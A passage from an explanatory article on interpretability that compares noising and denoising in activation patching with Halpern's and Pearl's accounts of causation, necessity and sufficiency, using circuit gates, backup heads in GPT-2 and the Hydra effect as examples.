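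The minimal noising sets are the causes under the modified definition. By Halpern's Theorem 2.3, each of their members is a cause by itself under the 2001 and 2005 definitions. In a monotone circuit, every component that is a cause by itself under those two definitions also belongs to a minimal noising set. Suppose that, with the other components at some mixture of clean and corrupted values, the answer appears when *A* is clean and disappears when *A* is corrupted. The corrupted components in the second run form a noising set, which we can shrink to a minimal one. The minimal set must still contain *A*, because the answer appears when the others are corrupted without *A*. So in monotone circuits the three definitions pick out the same components, and differ only in whether a component counts as a cause by itself or as part of one.

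Real networks can break both assumptions. If our list contains only attention heads, noising all of them still leaves clean embeddings in the residual stream, so step 1 fails. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found a clear violation of monotonicity in GPT-2 small, on the name-completion task that Wang and colleagues studied. Noising the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average, but noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Noising every head lowered it less than noising the circuit alone on 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs.

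They explain this as an interaction between the circuit and the other 118 heads. Noising the other heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is noised. The other heads therefore support the right name when the circuit is working and the wrong name when it is not. If the threshold for counting the answer as present lies between the logit difference with only the circuit noised and the logit difference with all heads noised, noising the circuit removes the answer, and noising the remaining heads as well brings it back.

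### Sorting a network's connections into gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use the difference between noising and denoising to classify the connections in a real network. They patch edges, which carry one component's output to another's input. Besides AND and OR gates, they define an ADDER gate, in which each incoming edge makes its own contribution to the receiving component.

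Noising one edge at a time should find the edges of AND and ADDER gates, and denoising one at a time should find those of OR and ADDER gates. Chen and colleagues therefore build one circuit with each method and label an edge AND if it appears only in the noising circuit, OR if it appears only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER if it appears in both. For the labels to be right, the two circuits must have about the same number of edges. If the noising circuit is much larger, it includes ADDER edges that the denoising circuit leaves out, and the procedure mislabels them as AND.

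Chen and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small with three tasks: the name task, completing a range of years with a later year, and choosing a pronoun that agrees with its subject. They used three existing search methods. ACDC removes edges one by one and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a set amount. EAP estimates the effect of every edge from gradients. Edge Pruning uses optimisation to select which edges to keep.

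To check the labels, they removed one or two edges leading into the same component and measured the change in the model's output probabilities. The figures below give the receiving component's remaining effect on the output as KL divergence, which increases as two probability distributions differ more.

| Gate | Both edges kept | One edge removed | Both edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0 |
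| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0 |

The results fit the AND and OR labels well. Chen and colleagues also compared the edges with the known roles of GPT-2's heads on the name task. AND gates mostly combined edges from heads with different roles, such as detecting a repeated name and attending to the previous token. OR gates almost always received edges from heads with the same role, which suggests that these edges are interchangeable.

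The proportions depend heavily on the search method. In a 100-edge circuit for the name task, ACDC found between 28 and 37 edges of each type, whereas Edge Pruning found 66 ADDER edges in a circuit of the same size. Chen and colleagues explain that Edge Pruning favours edges with large individual effects, while the edges of an AND or OR gate share one effect. We therefore can't infer from these figures how common each gate is in GPT-2 itself.

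The ADDER label also has no direct counterpart among causes of a yes-or-no event. If two edges each add 2 to the lead, both are needed to reach a threshold of 3, but either is enough to reach a threshold of 1. The same gate therefore behaves as AND or OR depending on the event we choose to explain.

### Faithful circuits and complete circuits

Chen and colleagues call a circuit faithful if the model still performs the task when everything outside the circuit has corrupted values, and complete if the model fails when the circuit itself has corrupted values. They show that the smallest faithful circuit contains every AND edge but only one edge from each OR gate, whereas the smallest complete circuit contains every OR edge but only one from each AND gate. Both contain every ADDER edge.

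For AND and OR gates, this is a case of the hitting-set result. A faithful circuit is a denoising set and a complete circuit is a noising set, so making a circuit as small as possible by one standard can leave out components the other requires. This happens when ACDC noises an OR gate. It removes the first edge because the output doesn't change, then keeps the second because the output now depends on it alone. The resulting circuit is faithful, but it omits an edge that is as much a cause as the one it keeps.

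Combining the two directions made the circuits more complete. The table shows the model's accuracy on the name task after Chen and colleagues removed a 1,000-edge circuit. Lower accuracy means the circuit contained more of what the model was using.

| Search method | Noising only | Denoising only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| EAP | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

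Most of the improvement here comes from denoising, and adding noising gains little. Using both does keep the circuits about as faithful as those from noising, while circuits from denoising alone are less faithful. In the first version of the paper, Chen and colleagues acknowledged that without a significant gain in faithfulness, it was hard to show that their circuits were better than existing ones.

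Chen and colleagues also note that other gates may exist that their comparison can't identify, such as XOR, which is active when exactly one of its two inputs is. The circuit that needs an odd number of active components is a three-input version of XOR. Single noising and single denoising both change its output, so the procedure would label its edges ADDER. If the output of the two-out-of-three circuit switches between two levels, neither single noising nor single denoising detects any of its inputs.

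### How common is redundancy in language models?

In 2024, Mueller cautioned that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. This is the OR case, where several active components are each enough to produce the same effect. Mueller distinguished it from backups that take over after damage, which researchers had already found. Mueller also argued that when several components support one output, their contributions often add up, so each has a measurable effect and patching one component at a time can find them.

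Chen and colleagues later found OR edges, which are evidence of overdetermination, at least in GPT-2 small. Removing one edge changes only what the receiving component reads, not the other sender's output. The other sender therefore can't have switched on in response, and both signals must already have been present. But the evidence concerns effects on a receiving component across a task, so it doesn't show how often a particular answer on a particular prompt had two sufficient causes.

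Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested for redundancy between heads by noising them together and subtracting the sum of their separate effects from the joint effect. In the OR circuit, the joint effect is 1 and the separate effects are 0, so the difference is positive. In the AND circuit, the joint effect is 1 and the separate effects add up to 2, so the difference is negative. They found negative differences, from −0.004 to −0.503, for all 36 pairs of a head that steers the name movers away from the repeated name and an earlier head that supplies it with information. This fits a chain in which each head depends on the other.

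The evidence for redundancy was more mixed. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 had been classed as backups for the name movers, and each interacted negatively with the rest of the network, as an OR input would. But when Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised the name movers as a group, the effects of these three heads changed by at most 0.02. A negative interaction with the whole network therefore doesn't show that a head is redundant with any particular group. Other heads became more important after the name movers were removed, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that the direct contribution of the known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

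Interactions between components are widespread, even where their form is unclear. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked heads by noising and by denoising, then correlated the two rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differ by one word. For the name task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, it was only 0.15. They think overdetermination is probably frequent because neural networks contain so much redundancy, but these correlations don't separate it from other interactions.

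An exhaustive search for redundant causes is infeasible. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that a complete causal account of *n* components requires intervening on every subset, which takes 2ⁿ forward passes. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, that is about 2 × 10⁴³ forward passes per prompt pair.

*Slaying the Hydra* describes a search that needs less computation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues noise randomly drawn sets of heads, make the heads in high-scoring sets more likely to be drawn again, and gradually reduce the size of the sets. They tested the method on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In all three models, starting with large sets gave better circuits than training on single heads throughout, according to their estimates of both faithfulness and the damage from removing the circuit.

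However, the average gain over exact single-head noising was small on these tasks. With one configuration per model, the method averaged 0.65 for removal damage and 0.59 for faithfulness, where the maximum is 1. Ranking heads by their individual noising effects gave 0.64 and 0.59. Because these are averages, single-head noising may still have missed redundant causes on individual prompts.

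## What do they find when a backup component takes over?

A backup component does little until the primary component, which normally produces the answer, stops working. In an OR circuit, by contrast, the redundant components are all active at once. Philosophers call the backup case preemption, and Mueller classes the backup heads in language models as examples of it. If nothing is frozen, noising can miss the primary component, and denoising can make the backup's route look like a cause of an answer it did not produce. Freezing the backup at its clean value corrects both errors.

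### The rock-throwing model

If the only variables in the story of Suzy and Billy are the two throws and the bottle, the story is an OR circuit, and nothing distinguishes Suzy from Billy. Halpern therefore adds a variable for whether each rock hits:

- *SH* = *ST*. Suzy's rock hits if she throws.
- *BH* = *BT* and not *SH*. Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's rock does not hit.
- *BS* = *SH* or *BH*. The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

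Both throw in the clean run. To apply patching we also need a corrupted run, in which neither throws.

| Run | *ST* | *BT* | *SH* | *BH* | *BS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise *ST* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise *ST*, freeze *BH* at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoise *ST* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoise *BT* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Denoise *BT*, freeze *BH* at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

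If we noise Suzy's throw, the bottle still breaks, because Billy's rock now hits it. The throw therefore fails the but-for test, which is AC2(aᵐ) with nothing frozen. If we also freeze *BH* at its clean value of 0, the bottle survives and AC2(aᵐ) holds. So Suzy's throw is a cause under the modified definition and, by Halpern's Theorem 2.3, under the other two.

Denoising Suzy's throw breaks the bottle, which satisfies the part of AC2(b) where nothing is reset. Resetting any of *SH*, *BH* and *BS* to their clean values adds no new runs, because they already have those values in the denoised run. AC2(bᵘ) adds only the case where Billy's throw also returns to its clean value, which is the clean run.

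Denoising Billy's throw breaks the bottle too, so his throw passes the same part of AC2(b). But AC2(b) also requires the bottle to break when we reset *BH* to its clean value of 0, and it doesn't break then. This witness fails under the 2001 definition, and therefore under the 2005 definition.

Halpern leaves it to the reader to check that no other witness works for Billy. His throw can affect the bottle only through *BH*, so *BH* can't be in *W*. The throw matters only if Suzy's rock misses, so *W* must set either *ST* or *SH* to 0. In every such case, AC2(b) requires the bottle to shatter when Billy throws, Suzy's rock misses and *BH* is reset to 0, but then nothing hits the bottle. Billy's throw is therefore not a cause under the 2001 or 2005 definition, and by Theorem 2.3 it is not even part of a cause under the modified one.

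Noising *ST* and denoising *BT* produce the same run. The first starts with both throwing and removes Suzy's throw, and the second starts with neither throwing and adds Billy's, so Billy throws alone in both. The two runs are also identical when *BH* is frozen, so the same frozen run satisfies AC2(aᵐ) for Suzy and violates AC2(b) for Billy.

Without freezing, the two throws give the same results: noising either one leaves the bottle broken, and denoising either one breaks it. The lightning and the match gave this pattern when either was enough to start the fire. In the gun example, we exposed the false cause by corrupting only part of *W*, as AC2(bᵘ) requires. That doesn't work here, because the bottle still breaks when we remove Suzy's throw and leave Billy's in place. We have to reset a variable between Billy's throw and the bottle.

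This limits a remedy Mueller proposes for redundancy, which counts a component as causal if removing it harms the behaviour or injecting it produces the behaviour. In the rock-throwing model, Suzy's throw counts as a cause under this rule because of denoising, but so does Billy's.

### Which variable is the backup?

A backup head's output corresponds to *BH*, whether Billy's rock hits. If the head is fully idle on both prompts, its output is the same in both runs, so patching it in either direction changes nothing. Billy's throw corresponds to whatever lets the backup act, such as an earlier head that gives it the right name. In that case, plain denoising makes the earlier head look like a cause and misses the backup head.

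A backup can also be active without affecting the output, because the primary component overrides it further downstream. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses this arrangement to prove a limit on what researchers can learn from the intact model. Let *q* be the primary's signal and *a* the backup's activation, and let the output be

*q* + (1 − *q*)*a*.

In the intact model, *q* and *a* are both 1. Removing the backup alone leaves the output at 1. The derivative of the output with respect to *a* is 1 − *q*, which is 0, so small changes to *a* have no effect either. An irrelevant component with an activation of 1 gives the same results. Removing the backup lowers the output from 1 to 0 only if we have already removed the primary.

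When *q* and *a* are each 0 or 1, this is the rock-throwing formula, with *q* as Suzy's throw and *a* as Billy's. The proof covers measurements on the intact model, which include single-component noising but not denoising. If *q* and *a* are both 0 in the corrupted run, restoring *a* raises the output to 1, while restoring an irrelevant component leaves it at 0. Denoising can therefore find a backup of this kind when noising can't. To show that the backup's route was inactive on the clean prompt, we also need a variable for the product (1 − *q*)*a*, which corresponds to *BH*. Resetting it to 0 in the denoised run returns the output to 0.

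### Partial and complete compensation

Mueller writes that simple ablation would find the primary component, but would find the backup only after the primary had been ablated. The first claim is false in the rock-throwing model, where noising Suzy's throw does not change the outcome. Whether it holds in a network depends on how much the backup compensates for the ablated primary.

Suppose a primary head adds 3 to the lead of "Rome", and a backup head adds *c* if the primary is at its corrupted value. The lead is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Noising the primary gives a lead of *c*, so the noising effect is 3 − *c*.

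| *c* | Lead after noising the primary | Noising effect | Exceeds 1.5? | Lead with the backup also frozen at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | No | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Yes | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | Yes | 0 |

If *c* is 1, noising finds the primary whether we look at the score or at the event that the lead exceeds 1.5. If *c* is 3, noising finds nothing. If *c* is 2, noising lowers the score but does not remove the event, so the compensation is partial for the score and complete for the event, and Mueller's claim holds for only one of them. With the backup frozen, noising the primary removes the event in all three cases.

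Denoising whatever enables the backup also gives a lead of *c*, because it produces the same run. In this example, noising misses the primary at exactly the thresholds where denoising makes the backup's route look like a cause. In a real network, where the clean and corrupted prompts also differ in other components, one error can occur without the other.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers first found backups of this kind by accident. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues had identified three name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output. To check for others, they knocked out all three at once, replacing each head's output with its average over prompts that used the same sentence template but three unrelated names. The average logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.38, so the right name still had a large lead.

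This knockout is the but-for test applied to the three heads as a set. Wang and colleagues had already used path patching to noise each head with every other head frozen at its clean value, and found that the name movers had large effects. The knockout corresponds to noising Suzy's throw with *BH* free to change, and path patching corresponds to noising it with *BH* frozen, except that the knockout tests the whole group while path patching tests one head at a time.

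With the name movers still knocked out, Wang and colleagues searched again for heads that directly affected the logits. They called the eight with the strongest effects "backup name movers". Before the knockout, only four of these closely resembled name movers. Of the other four, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first mention of the repeated name, and one seemed to copy the subject of each clause.

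A large effect after the knockout doesn't show that the knockout changed the head. The knockout can't change the output of head 9.0, one of the eight, because two of the name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, are in the same layer and the third, 10.0, is in a later one. Unlike Billy's rock, head 9.0 doesn't start to act when the primary fails. Its measured direct effect can still change, because Wang and colleagues count paths through MLPs as direct, and the knockout alters what the later MLPs and the final layer norm receive.

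Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so could teach it to tolerate damage. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout.

They used factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". For each prompt, they replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on a different prompt. They did this with 15 different prompts because the results varied substantially from one replacement to another. They measured how much every layer contributed directly to the logit of the model's preferred token before and after the replacement.

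In the examples McGrath and colleagues show, attention layer 20 contributed more after they ablated an earlier attention layer. The other attention layers hardly changed. Several late MLP layers that had been lowering the logit of the preferred token lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues call these examples largely anecdotal, but they also compared two measures of a layer's importance across the whole dataset: its direct contribution and the loss from ablating it. The direct contribution was larger for most prompts and layers.

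That comparison has a counterpart in AC2(aᵐ). Ablating a layer and letting the rest respond is a run with *W* empty. The direct contribution corresponds to removing the layer's output while everything downstream keeps its clean value, so *W* contains all the later components. If the direct contribution is larger, freezing those components reveals a dependence that their response otherwise hides. However, the compensation was usually incomplete, and McGrath and colleagues note that the total effect decreases on average. Noising would therefore still give many primary layers a positive score, as Mueller expects, but the score would be too low.

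### Freezing the backups in GPT-2

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the name movers and their backups with and without freezing. They used the same name-completion task, but their corrupted prompts kept the first two names and replaced only the repeated mention with a third name. They measured how far noising lowered the logit difference.

| Noising effect | Name movers | Backups |
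|---|---|---|
| Nothing frozen | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Averaged over sets of frozen heads | 1.16 | 0.60 |

Plain noising ranks the backups far above the name movers they are supposed to back up, so both halves of Mueller's claim fail on this task. Noising the name movers has almost no effect, while noising the backups has a substantial effect even though the name movers are still working. If the backups were idle in the clean run, noising them would have an effect close to zero. Freezing other heads at their clean values reverses the ranking.

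The top row reports but-for tests, and the runs behind the bottom row have the form of AC2(aᵐ) with various choices of *W*. Both rows are averages over prompt pairs, and the text gives no margin of error. The backups' score falls slightly with freezing, which can happen because freezing later heads blocks any effect that passes through them.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* tests the compensation more directly by removing the name movers and then preventing other heads from responding. The experiment has three steps:

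1. Run GPT-2 small on the name task and record the lead of the right name. The average was 2.57.
2. Set the outputs of the three name movers to zero and let everything else respond. The average lead fell to 2.29.
3. Keep the name movers at zero, freeze eight other heads at their outputs from step 1, and record the further loss.

One group, chosen by the paper's own method, contained the eight heads whose ablation effect grew most after the name movers were removed. The other groups included the documented backups, eight random heads, and the eight heads whose activity correlated most closely with that of the name movers. The table gives means and standard deviations over four samples of 96 prompts, with the remaining lead calculated from the means.

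| Heads frozen in step 3 | Further loss | Remaining lead |
|---|---|---|
| Documented backups | 0.57 ± 0.09 | 1.72 |
| Heads whose effect grew most | 0.90 ± 0.07 | 1.39 |
| Random heads | 0.27 ± 0.37 | 2.02 |
| Heads most correlated with the name movers | 1.97 ± 0.06 | 0.32 |

Step 2 is the but-for test for the three name movers as a set, and step 3 tests AC2(aᵐ) with the eight frozen heads as *W*. The frozen heads keep their clean outputs, so the whole 2.25 fall from 2.57 comes from removing the name movers. The fall is 0.28 when everything can respond.

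Suppose these averages were the leads on a single prompt and the threshold were 2. Removing only the name movers would not remove the event, but removing them while freezing the documented backups would. Some minimal subset of the three name movers would then be a cause under the modified definition. To find out which subset, we would have to test the heads separately, as AC3 requires.

Step 3 also tests the backups as a cause, just as one run in the rock-throwing model tested both throws. If the backups are the candidate cause and the name movers are in *W* at zero, AC2(b) requires the event to happen when the backups have their clean outputs. At a threshold of 2, the event doesn't happen, so this witness fails. After the knockout, the backups preserve the answer only by changing their outputs.

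The comparison with random heads is weaker than the difference in means implies, because the loss for the documented backups is 0.30 larger than for the random heads, but the random result has a standard deviation of 0.37. The gap is 0.63 for the eight heads that the paper's method selected. Only four of those eight are documented backups, so at least some of the compensation probably comes from heads outside the original list. *Conditional Co-Ablation* also warns that a large loss does not identify a group as the true backups. That matters for describing the circuit, but not for AC2(aᵐ), which allows us to freeze any components at their clean values.

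The usual event is that the right name scores above the wrong one, and on average this still occurs in every row. Even with the correlated heads frozen, the right name leads by 0.32. The same intervention could reverse the answer on individual prompts with a smaller lead, but the published averages don't show how often this happens.

### Do backups switch on?

In the rock-throwing model, Billy's rock either hits or misses. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation in language models is usually gradual. On their account, a compensating component already responds to the primary component's signal in the clean run, and ablation only reveals that response. They call the compensating component a counterweight if its contribution to the right answer rises as the primary's signal falls.

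A single ablation can't distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on, because both contribute more afterwards. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the primary signal in steps. They asked four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons from their activation on the original statement towards their activation on a version with the opposite truth value. At each step they measured how much certain downstream neurons and other fixed directions in the network contributed to the right verdict.

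A backup that switches on should contribute a constant amount until the signal falls far enough, and then contribute more, while a counterweight that responds in proportion should change its contribution in a straight line as the signal falls. Of the 81 downstream directions Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. They fitted lines to the two ends and the midpoint, then predicted the contributions at two intermediate steps. The median error was within 9% of each response's range. Other smooth curves could fit about as well, and the response levelled off when they pushed the signal beyond its value on the opposite statement.

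They ran a similar test on the name task in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. The measurements in *Conditional Co-Ablation* also show a gradual response, although the paper describes the backups as dormant. When the researchers reduced the name movers' outputs by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the average size of the backups' outputs rose by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%.

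We test the primary the same way whether the response is sudden or gradual, by freezing the compensating component at its clean value and noising the primary. But the result for the compensating component itself may differ. In the earlier example with *a* and *b*, the later component *b* opposed the answer, and opposed it less when we noised *a*. Noising *b* raises the lead, and denoising it lowers the lead. A component like *b* can keep plain noising from detecting the primary, but plain denoising won't make *b* look like a cause, the way it did for Billy's throw.

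GPT-2's heads seem to include both kinds. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measured how much each group contributed directly to the right name's lead before and after removing the name movers.

| Heads | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

The documented backup heads already contributed positively to the right name before the primary was removed, and they contributed more afterwards. Part of their contribution therefore resembles an OR circuit, and part appears only after the removal. The other heads' total contribution to the right name was negative before the removal and positive afterwards. Rescaling by the final layer norm can't explain this reversal, because multiplying every contribution by the same positive number would leave their total negative.

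Together, the two groups replaced about 90% of what the name movers had contributed, and slightly more than half of that came from heads outside the documented list. If a researcher freezes only the documented backups, the other heads still compensate, and the researcher will underestimate how much the answer depended on the name movers.

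## Does noising test necessity and denoising sufficiency?

Yes, they do in a narrow sense. Noising a component tests whether its clean value was necessary for the answer on one prompt, given one alternative value and one choice of what to freeze. Denoising tests whether its clean value is sufficient for the answer given one corrupted background. Interpretability researchers often use "necessary" and "sufficient" more broadly, and causal theorists use them in several other senses.

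### The usual reading

Heimersheim and Nanda write that noising shows which activations are necessary to maintain the clean behaviour, and denoising shows which are sufficient to restore it. They add that neither property implies the other. Bayat Makou and colleagues also link noising to necessity and denoising to sufficiency. So does *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models, the models that score a chatbot's answers during training. It recommends noising to find "which components must be intact".

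*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) scores noising and denoising on a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run. In our landmark example, the lead of "Rome" was 4 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted prompt. Noising the MLP gave a lead of 1, so the necessity score is (1 + 3)/7, or 0.57. Denoising it gave a lead of −1, so the sufficiency score is (−1 + 3)/7, or 0.29. A lower necessity score means the component is more necessary, because noising it brings the model closer to the corrupted run.

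Some researchers test necessity without noising. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with an average. It calls a component necessary if this removes nearly all of the model's preference for the grammatically correct continuation. Mean ablation and noising can give different answers.

In logic, *X* is necessary for *Y* if *Y* never happens without *X*, and sufficient if *Y* always happens with *X*. One patched run covers a single case, so it can refute such a claim but can't establish it. If "Rome" stays ahead after noising, the MLP's clean value is not necessary in the strict sense. If "Rome" falls behind, the clean value was needed in that run, but the model might still produce "Rome" without it on another prompt. The words "maintain" and "restore" limit each claim to a particular starting run, which makes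 the claims testable.

### What the mediation formulas measure

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues say that the natural indirect effect (NIE) measures necessity and the pure indirect effect (PIE) measures sufficiency. Both terms come from causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. The NIE is the noising effect defined earlier, *Y*(*x*) − *Y*(*x*, *M*(*x′*)), where *x* is the clean prompt and *x′* is the corrupted prompt. The PIE is the denoising effect, *Y*(*x′*, *M*(*x*)) − *Y*(*x′*).

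Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn in a footnote that Pearl used the name "natural indirect effect" differently. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) discusses a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin. To find the natural indirect effect, we withhold the drug and give each patient the aspirin they would have taken if they had taken the drug. If the drug corresponds to the clean prompt and aspirin to the component, this is denoising, so Pearl's natural indirect effect is what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the PIE. Swapping the two prompts in Pearl's formula gives the noising effect with its sign reversed.

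One of Pearl's patients takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug helps only if the patient also takes aspirin. If we assume that aspirin alone does nothing, the four possible runs are:

| Drug | Aspirin | Recovers? | Patching equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Clean run |
| Yes | No | No | Noise the aspirin |
| No | Yes | No | Denoise the aspirin |
| No | No | No | Corrupted run |

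Aspirin is necessary for the treated patient's recovery but not sufficient to make the untreated patient recover. With recovery coded as 1, the noising effect is 1 and the denoising effect is 0. A reader who sees only a natural indirect effect of 0 could wrongly conclude that the aspirin didn't matter to the treated patient.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the noising effect always equals the denoising effect plus the interaction between the component and its bypass. The interaction is 1 for this patient. They also show what determines its size:

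interaction = δ*M*ᵀ *H* δ*B*

Here δ*M* and δ*B* are the changes in the component and in its bypass between the two prompts, and *H* measures the average curvature of the function that turns the residual stream into the output. The interaction is zero if either change is zero, or if the effects of the two changes add up. Noising and denoising then give the same score.

This happens often in the small transformers that researchers compile from programs to test circuit-finding methods against a known circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction in 99 of 129 such models. A method that confuses necessity with sufficiency could therefore do well on most of them and still fail on a trained language model.

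A component can have equal noising and denoising scores but pass only one of the two tests for an event, or neither. Suppose noising lowers the lead by *e* and denoising raises it by the same *e*. The component passes the necessity test if noising removes the event, which happens when the clean lead minus *e* is at or below the threshold. It passes the sufficiency test if denoising restores the event, which happens when the corrupted lead plus *e* is above the threshold. It can pass both at the same threshold only if *e* is more than half the gap between the clean and corrupted leads. In the landmark example the gap is 7, so *e* must exceed 3.5. If *e* is 3, the noised lead is 1 and the denoised lead is 0, so the component passes only the necessity test at a threshold of 2, only the sufficiency test at −1, and neither at 0.5.

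### Necessity and sufficiency as conditions on a cause

Halpern calls AC2(a) a necessity condition and AC2(b) a sufficiency condition. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) labels them "AC2(necessity)" and "AC2(sufficiency)". When the clean prompt is the context, noising with clean frozen values tests a form of AC2(a) and denoising tests one case of AC2(b), which fits the usual reading that noising tests necessity and denoising tests sufficiency.

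However, Halpern's two conditions apply together, to the same candidate with the same frozen values. Noising and denoising use different frozen values, and in each experiment the choice of values already settles the other condition. None of the three definitions therefore requires a component to pass both experiments to be a cause. For example, each input of an AND circuit is a cause under all three, although denoising it alone restores nothing.

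Sander Beckers argues in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* that AC2(b) hardly expresses causal sufficiency. It allows variables to be frozen at values that didn't occur, so the combination of events it counts as sufficient may never have happened. The same is true of denoising when we ask about the clean prompt. The MLP's Colosseum output may produce "Rome" when the components around it hold their Louvre values, but that combination didn't occur on the Colosseum prompt.

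Beckers starts instead from the idea that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Suzy's throw wasn't necessary for the bottle to break, because Billy's rock would have broken it otherwise. But her throw and the fact that Billy's rock missed were together sufficient, and the set is not sufficient without her throw. Noising a component while freezing others at their clean values tests necessity in this sense, with the frozen components as the rest of the set. Beckers combines six definitions of sufficiency with two interpretations of necessity and finds that one of the twelve resulting definitions is equivalent to Halpern's modified definition. None is equivalent to the 2001 or 2005 definition.

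Some kinds of sufficiency are much stronger than anything one denoising run can show. Halpern and Pearl defined "strong causation" in 2005 by adding a further condition, which they considered too strong for ordinary causation:

AC2(c) requires [*X* ← *x*, *W* ← *w*] φ for every possible setting *w* of *W*.

Beckers thinks that AC2(c) captures a form of causal sufficiency. A denoising run checks this condition only for the corrupted setting. If the run doesn't restore the answer, AC2(c) fails for that *W*, but if it does, all the other settings still need to be checked.

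The result also depends on which variables *W* contains. In the circuit where any two of three components are enough, denoising *A* doesn't restore the answer because *B* and *C* are both corrupted, so *A* fails AC2(c) if *W* contains both. If *W* contains only *B*, then *A* is sufficient, because *C* keeps its clean value, and *A* and *C* produce the answer whatever *B* does.

### Pearl's two probabilities

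Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency match the two patching directions closely, because they too start from different cases. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, which first appeared in 2000, define them for a cause *X* and an effect *Y* that are each true or false:

- The probability of necessity is the probability that *Y* would have been false if *X* had been false, given that both were true.
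- The probability of sufficiency is the probability that *Y* would have been true if *X* had been true, given that both were false.

Here *X* means that a component has its clean value, and *Y* means that the model gives the clean answer. Both are true in a clean run and false in a corrupted run, so the probability of necessity is the share of clean prompts on which noising the component removes the clean answer, and the probability of sufficiency is the share of corrupted prompts on which denoising it restores that answer.

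Tian and Pearl also define a probability of necessity and sufficiency, the probability that *Y* would occur if *X* did and would not occur if *X* did not. It equals the probability of necessity times the share of cases where *X* and *Y* are both true, plus the probability of sufficiency times the share where both are false. Suppose that, across 100 prompt pairs, patching one component removes the answer on 30 clean prompts and restores it on 60 corrupted prompts. Half of the prompts are clean, so the combined probability is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45.

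The share of pairs that pass both tests is a different figure, which could be anything from 0 to 30% in this example. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports this kind of joint rate, along with the rate for each test, for models that answer questions about images. The researchers test each example for necessity and sufficiency, using a clean run on the original image and a control run on a plain grey one. The joint rate shows whether the same examples pass both tests, which separate averages can't show.

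Statistical studies of people can usually only put bounds on Pearl's probabilities, but patching lets a researcher calculate them exactly for a given set of prompts.

The probability of necessity has no frozen variables, so it corresponds to ordinary noising and can miss a cause when a backup exists. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a bank that checks only men's credit and rejects all women. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and still rejected her, so her gender fails the but-for test. But if we hold fixed that she did not fail a credit check, changing her gender gets her the loan. Her credit score is not a cause, whichever variables we hold fixed. Urbaniak and colleagues call the test with variables held fixed "witnessed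 necessity", and it is the central condition of Halpern's modified definition.

### Does patching identify only a sufficient handle?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that a patching effect does not establish necessity. In their example, a researcher intervenes on some components, sees the behaviour change on average over many prompts, and calls those components "the mechanism". They argue that the researcher has found only a sufficient way to control the behaviour, and that other pathways may also be able to produce it. A claim of necessity, in their view, is about what would have happened on a specific input, and it requires us to state what we hold fixed.

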